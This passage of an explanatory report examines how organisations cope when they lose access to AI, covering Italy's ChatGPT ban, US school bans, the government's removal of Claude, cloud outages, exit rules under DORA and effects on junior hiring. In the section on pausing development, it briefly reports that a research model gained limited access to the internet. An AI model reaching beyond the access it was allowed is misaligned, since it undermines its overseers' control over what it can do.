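Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They used records of more than 36,000 people and found no significant change in overall output, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a reported bug, on a given day. People with newer accounts briefly produced slightly more, perhaps because they were no longer losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. In one test the paper cites, 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

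*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the block, estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7 per cent. The estimated loss therefore depends heavily on what researchers measure and whom they count, and most of the effects they found were brief.

Many Italians also got around the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, jumped within days, as did use of Tor, a network that conceals a user's address. Programmers could also legally use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, so they had lost only one new AI product. A company where AI writes most of the code, such as Anthropic, would presumably suffer much more if it lost every such tool.

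### Bans in American schools

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These bans apply to every company's AI, so they come closer than Italy's ban to testing dependence on the technology itself.

New York had imposed a similar restriction in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. The schools kept functioning without it, and New York dropped the restriction that May, when the head of its schools decided that students should learn about AI.

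Schools are probably among the easiest institutions to take AI out of. Most teachers taught without it until late 2022 and can do so again, and nobody loses a vital service if a student writes an essay unaided. A school ban also leaves students free to use AI at home, where they do much of the work that teachers worry about.

The new bans are only about three months old, so it is too early to judge their effects on learning. New York's rule allows a useful comparison because it covers 13-year-olds in middle school but not slightly older students in high school. If the younger group's unaided work improved relative to the older group's, the ban might be the reason. The comparison would be much weaker if most of the younger students kept using AI at home.

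### The removal of Claude from the US government

The largest withdrawal so far began with a contract dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

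Civilian agencies acted within days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the next week. FedScoop reported that civilian staff had been using Claude for tasks such as writing analytical reports, coding and summarising documents. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* describes agencies switching to rivals such as OpenAI.

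On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An organisation with a good exit plan would already have done this. On 26 March the California court suspended the order, and the GSA, which buys technology for much of the government, restored access to Claude. Nobody knows how much work the civilian agencies lost in those four weeks.

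The armed forces took longer to replace Anthropic's tools. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) relayed an early estimate that this could take several months or more. CBS News reported that commanders had to remove the tools from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), commanders could ask for an exemption only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists".

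Meanwhile the military went on using Claude in its campaign in Iran. According to newspaper reports summarised by McNamee in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, Claude was built into Maven, a Palantir system that helps choose targets, and the military kept it there while waiting for a replacement. The government had called Anthropic a security risk but didn't think it could stop using Claude at once.

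The Pentagon's deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) traced the last change to a memo of 2 April, which repeated an earlier one almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. The Pentagon probably reissued the memo because the court had suspended that label a week before, so the delay is only weak evidence that the technical work was difficult.

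Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael also wrote the memo that justified calling Anthropic a risk, so he had good reason to describe the change as easy.

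Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents or use AI in an email inbox. A different model alone would not supply those features, so the time difference does not by itself show how much the Pentagon lost.

Contractors had problems too. One switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that companies had to rebuild products for the government and didn't know what to do about work Claude had already helped produce. Replacing a model in software is much easier than tracing everything the old model wrote.

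### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, which led to two court cases. On 27 August the California court ruled that the President's order and one of the designations were unlawful, mainly because the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, although *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as divided.

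On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the other designation. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

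The withdrawal shows that a very large organisation can replace most of one company's AI in about half a year. The Pentagon had money, authority over its contractors and several willing rivals to buy from, and it had used Claude for only about two years. Michael said the Pentagon was mistaken to have been "solely reliant on one model".

Even so, suppliers are easy to replace only while their products are about equally good, and the government found it hard to ignore Anthropic when the company had something unusual to offer. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports that the California court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model at about the same time.

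The Pentagon now buys from more AI companies than before, rather than trying to do without the technology. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Buying from more companies has reduced the Pentagon's dependence on any single supplier, though it has probably become more dependent on AI overall.

### Outages

Anthropic cannot switch off the copies of Claude that the military runs, according to evidence that the government did not dispute in the California case. Most customers instead reach an AI model over the internet and lose access as soon as something between them and the model breaks.

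| Date | What failed | Approximate length | Services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI's servers | More than 10 hours | ChatGPT |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud in Virginia | 15 hours | Banks, messaging apps, the AI search service Perplexity |
| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft's cloud network | 8 hours | Airline check-in, office software |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic | 6 hours, with the worst in the first 3 | ChatGPT, Claude, the social network X |

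During the June outage, people could still use Claude or Google's Gemini. But the November outage interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, even though the two models come from rival companies and neither had failed. Sienicki and Sienicki's condition that a backup must not share the main system's fault therefore applies to networks and data centres as well as to models.

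There is little research on how outages affect work. In the best-known study, the accounting researchers Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded less while ChatGPT was down, especially in the shares of companies with fresh news. Some investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and waited or stayed out of the market when they couldn't. This is evidence that people rely on AI in their work, but waiting a few hours to trade doesn't show that they have lost the ability to read a company's accounts themselves.

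Short outages are a poor guide to the effects of losing AI permanently. Suppose an office receives 100 letters a day and can answer all of them with AI, but only 40 without it. If everyone hurries, it can answer 120 a day with AI. A one-day outage leaves 60 letters unanswered, and the office catches up in three days. After 60 working days without AI, it would have 3,600 unanswered letters and would need another 180 working days with AI to clear them. But in those 60 days the office could also hire people, simplify its letters or stop answering some of them. A short outage can therefore make dependence look milder than it is, because the backlog stays small, or more severe, because the office has no time to adapt.

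### Pausing development

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work for safety reasons. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

These pauses show that a leading AI company can briefly halt development despite strong competition. They reveal very little about dependence, because the public was not yet using the models involved. A hospital that relies on an existing model loses nothing when the next one arrives two weeks late. A government could therefore find it fairly easy to stop companies from training stronger models but very hard to withdraw the ones already in use. The longer it waits to stop a model, the more likely people are to have come to rely on it.

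### A few suppliers and the rules for leaving them

Financial authorities worry that many firms could lose the same supplier at once. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from major economies, listed reliance on a small number of AI suppliers among the main ways AI could endanger the financial system. In a survey that year by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model providers accounted for 44 per cent of all the AI model providers that financial firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73 per cent of the cloud providers. A bank may therefore have several models to choose from but find that most run in the same few companies' data centres.

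The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has required financial firms to prepare for such a loss since January 2025. It covers computer services in general, including AI that a firm buys from outside. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must

- write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it from time to time;
- identify alternatives, and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house;
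- be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming the service its customers get;
- have a contract that obliges the supplier to keep working during a suitable transition period.

Before they sign a contract, firms also have to consider whether it would make them too reliant on one supplier. European authorities directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly sells AI models.

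With such a plan, the American health department would have known its alternatives to Claude in advance. But a bank can satisfy the exit rules by planning to replace one AI model with another. DORA does not require it to keep enough staff to do the work without AI, so the rules mostly protect against dependence on a supplier.

Exit plans that work for one firm can also fail if many firms use them at once. If three AI companies each served 100 banks and had room for 10 more, and one of them failed, 100 banks would need a new supplier and only 20 would find a place. The Pentagon didn't have this problem, because it was one customer leaving a supplier that was still in business. Sri Lanka could buy rice abroad after its fertiliser ban for much the same reason.

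### Junior staff and manual fallbacks

Hiring may give an earlier sign of dependence on AI itself. If companies give AI the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from, they may save money for years and then find that they have too few experienced people. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

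This pattern would fit AI replacing beginners, but it has other possible causes. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made them cautious. Companies that cut costs often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so young people suffer first even when AI is not involved. Having fewer beginners also does not yet mean there is a shortage of skill.

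The effect on skills would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who each work for 40 years, so it needs 25 recruits a year. If it halves recruitment for ten years, it will have 875 members, an eighth fewer. But it will have 125 people in their first ten years of work instead of 250, and that gap will move up through the profession over the next three decades. The profession could resume normal recruitment at any time, but new recruits would take years to gain the experience of the people it hadn't hired.

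It is even less clear whether public bodies could go back to working by hand. The EU's AI Act will require that people can stop AI systems in high-risk uses, but not that organisations keep a manual way of doing the systems' work. Like Sienicki and Sienicki's hospital director, an agency that complies fully could still have no staff who can take over.

In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service, which shut down its network. Hospitals fell back on pen and paper. They kept emergency care going but cancelled many appointments, and the service needed about four months to restore its servers. The attack affected ordinary computers, not AI. Doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients, and they mainly lacked records, test results and a quick way to send them. Paper forms would have helped much less if AI had also been making many of the decisions.
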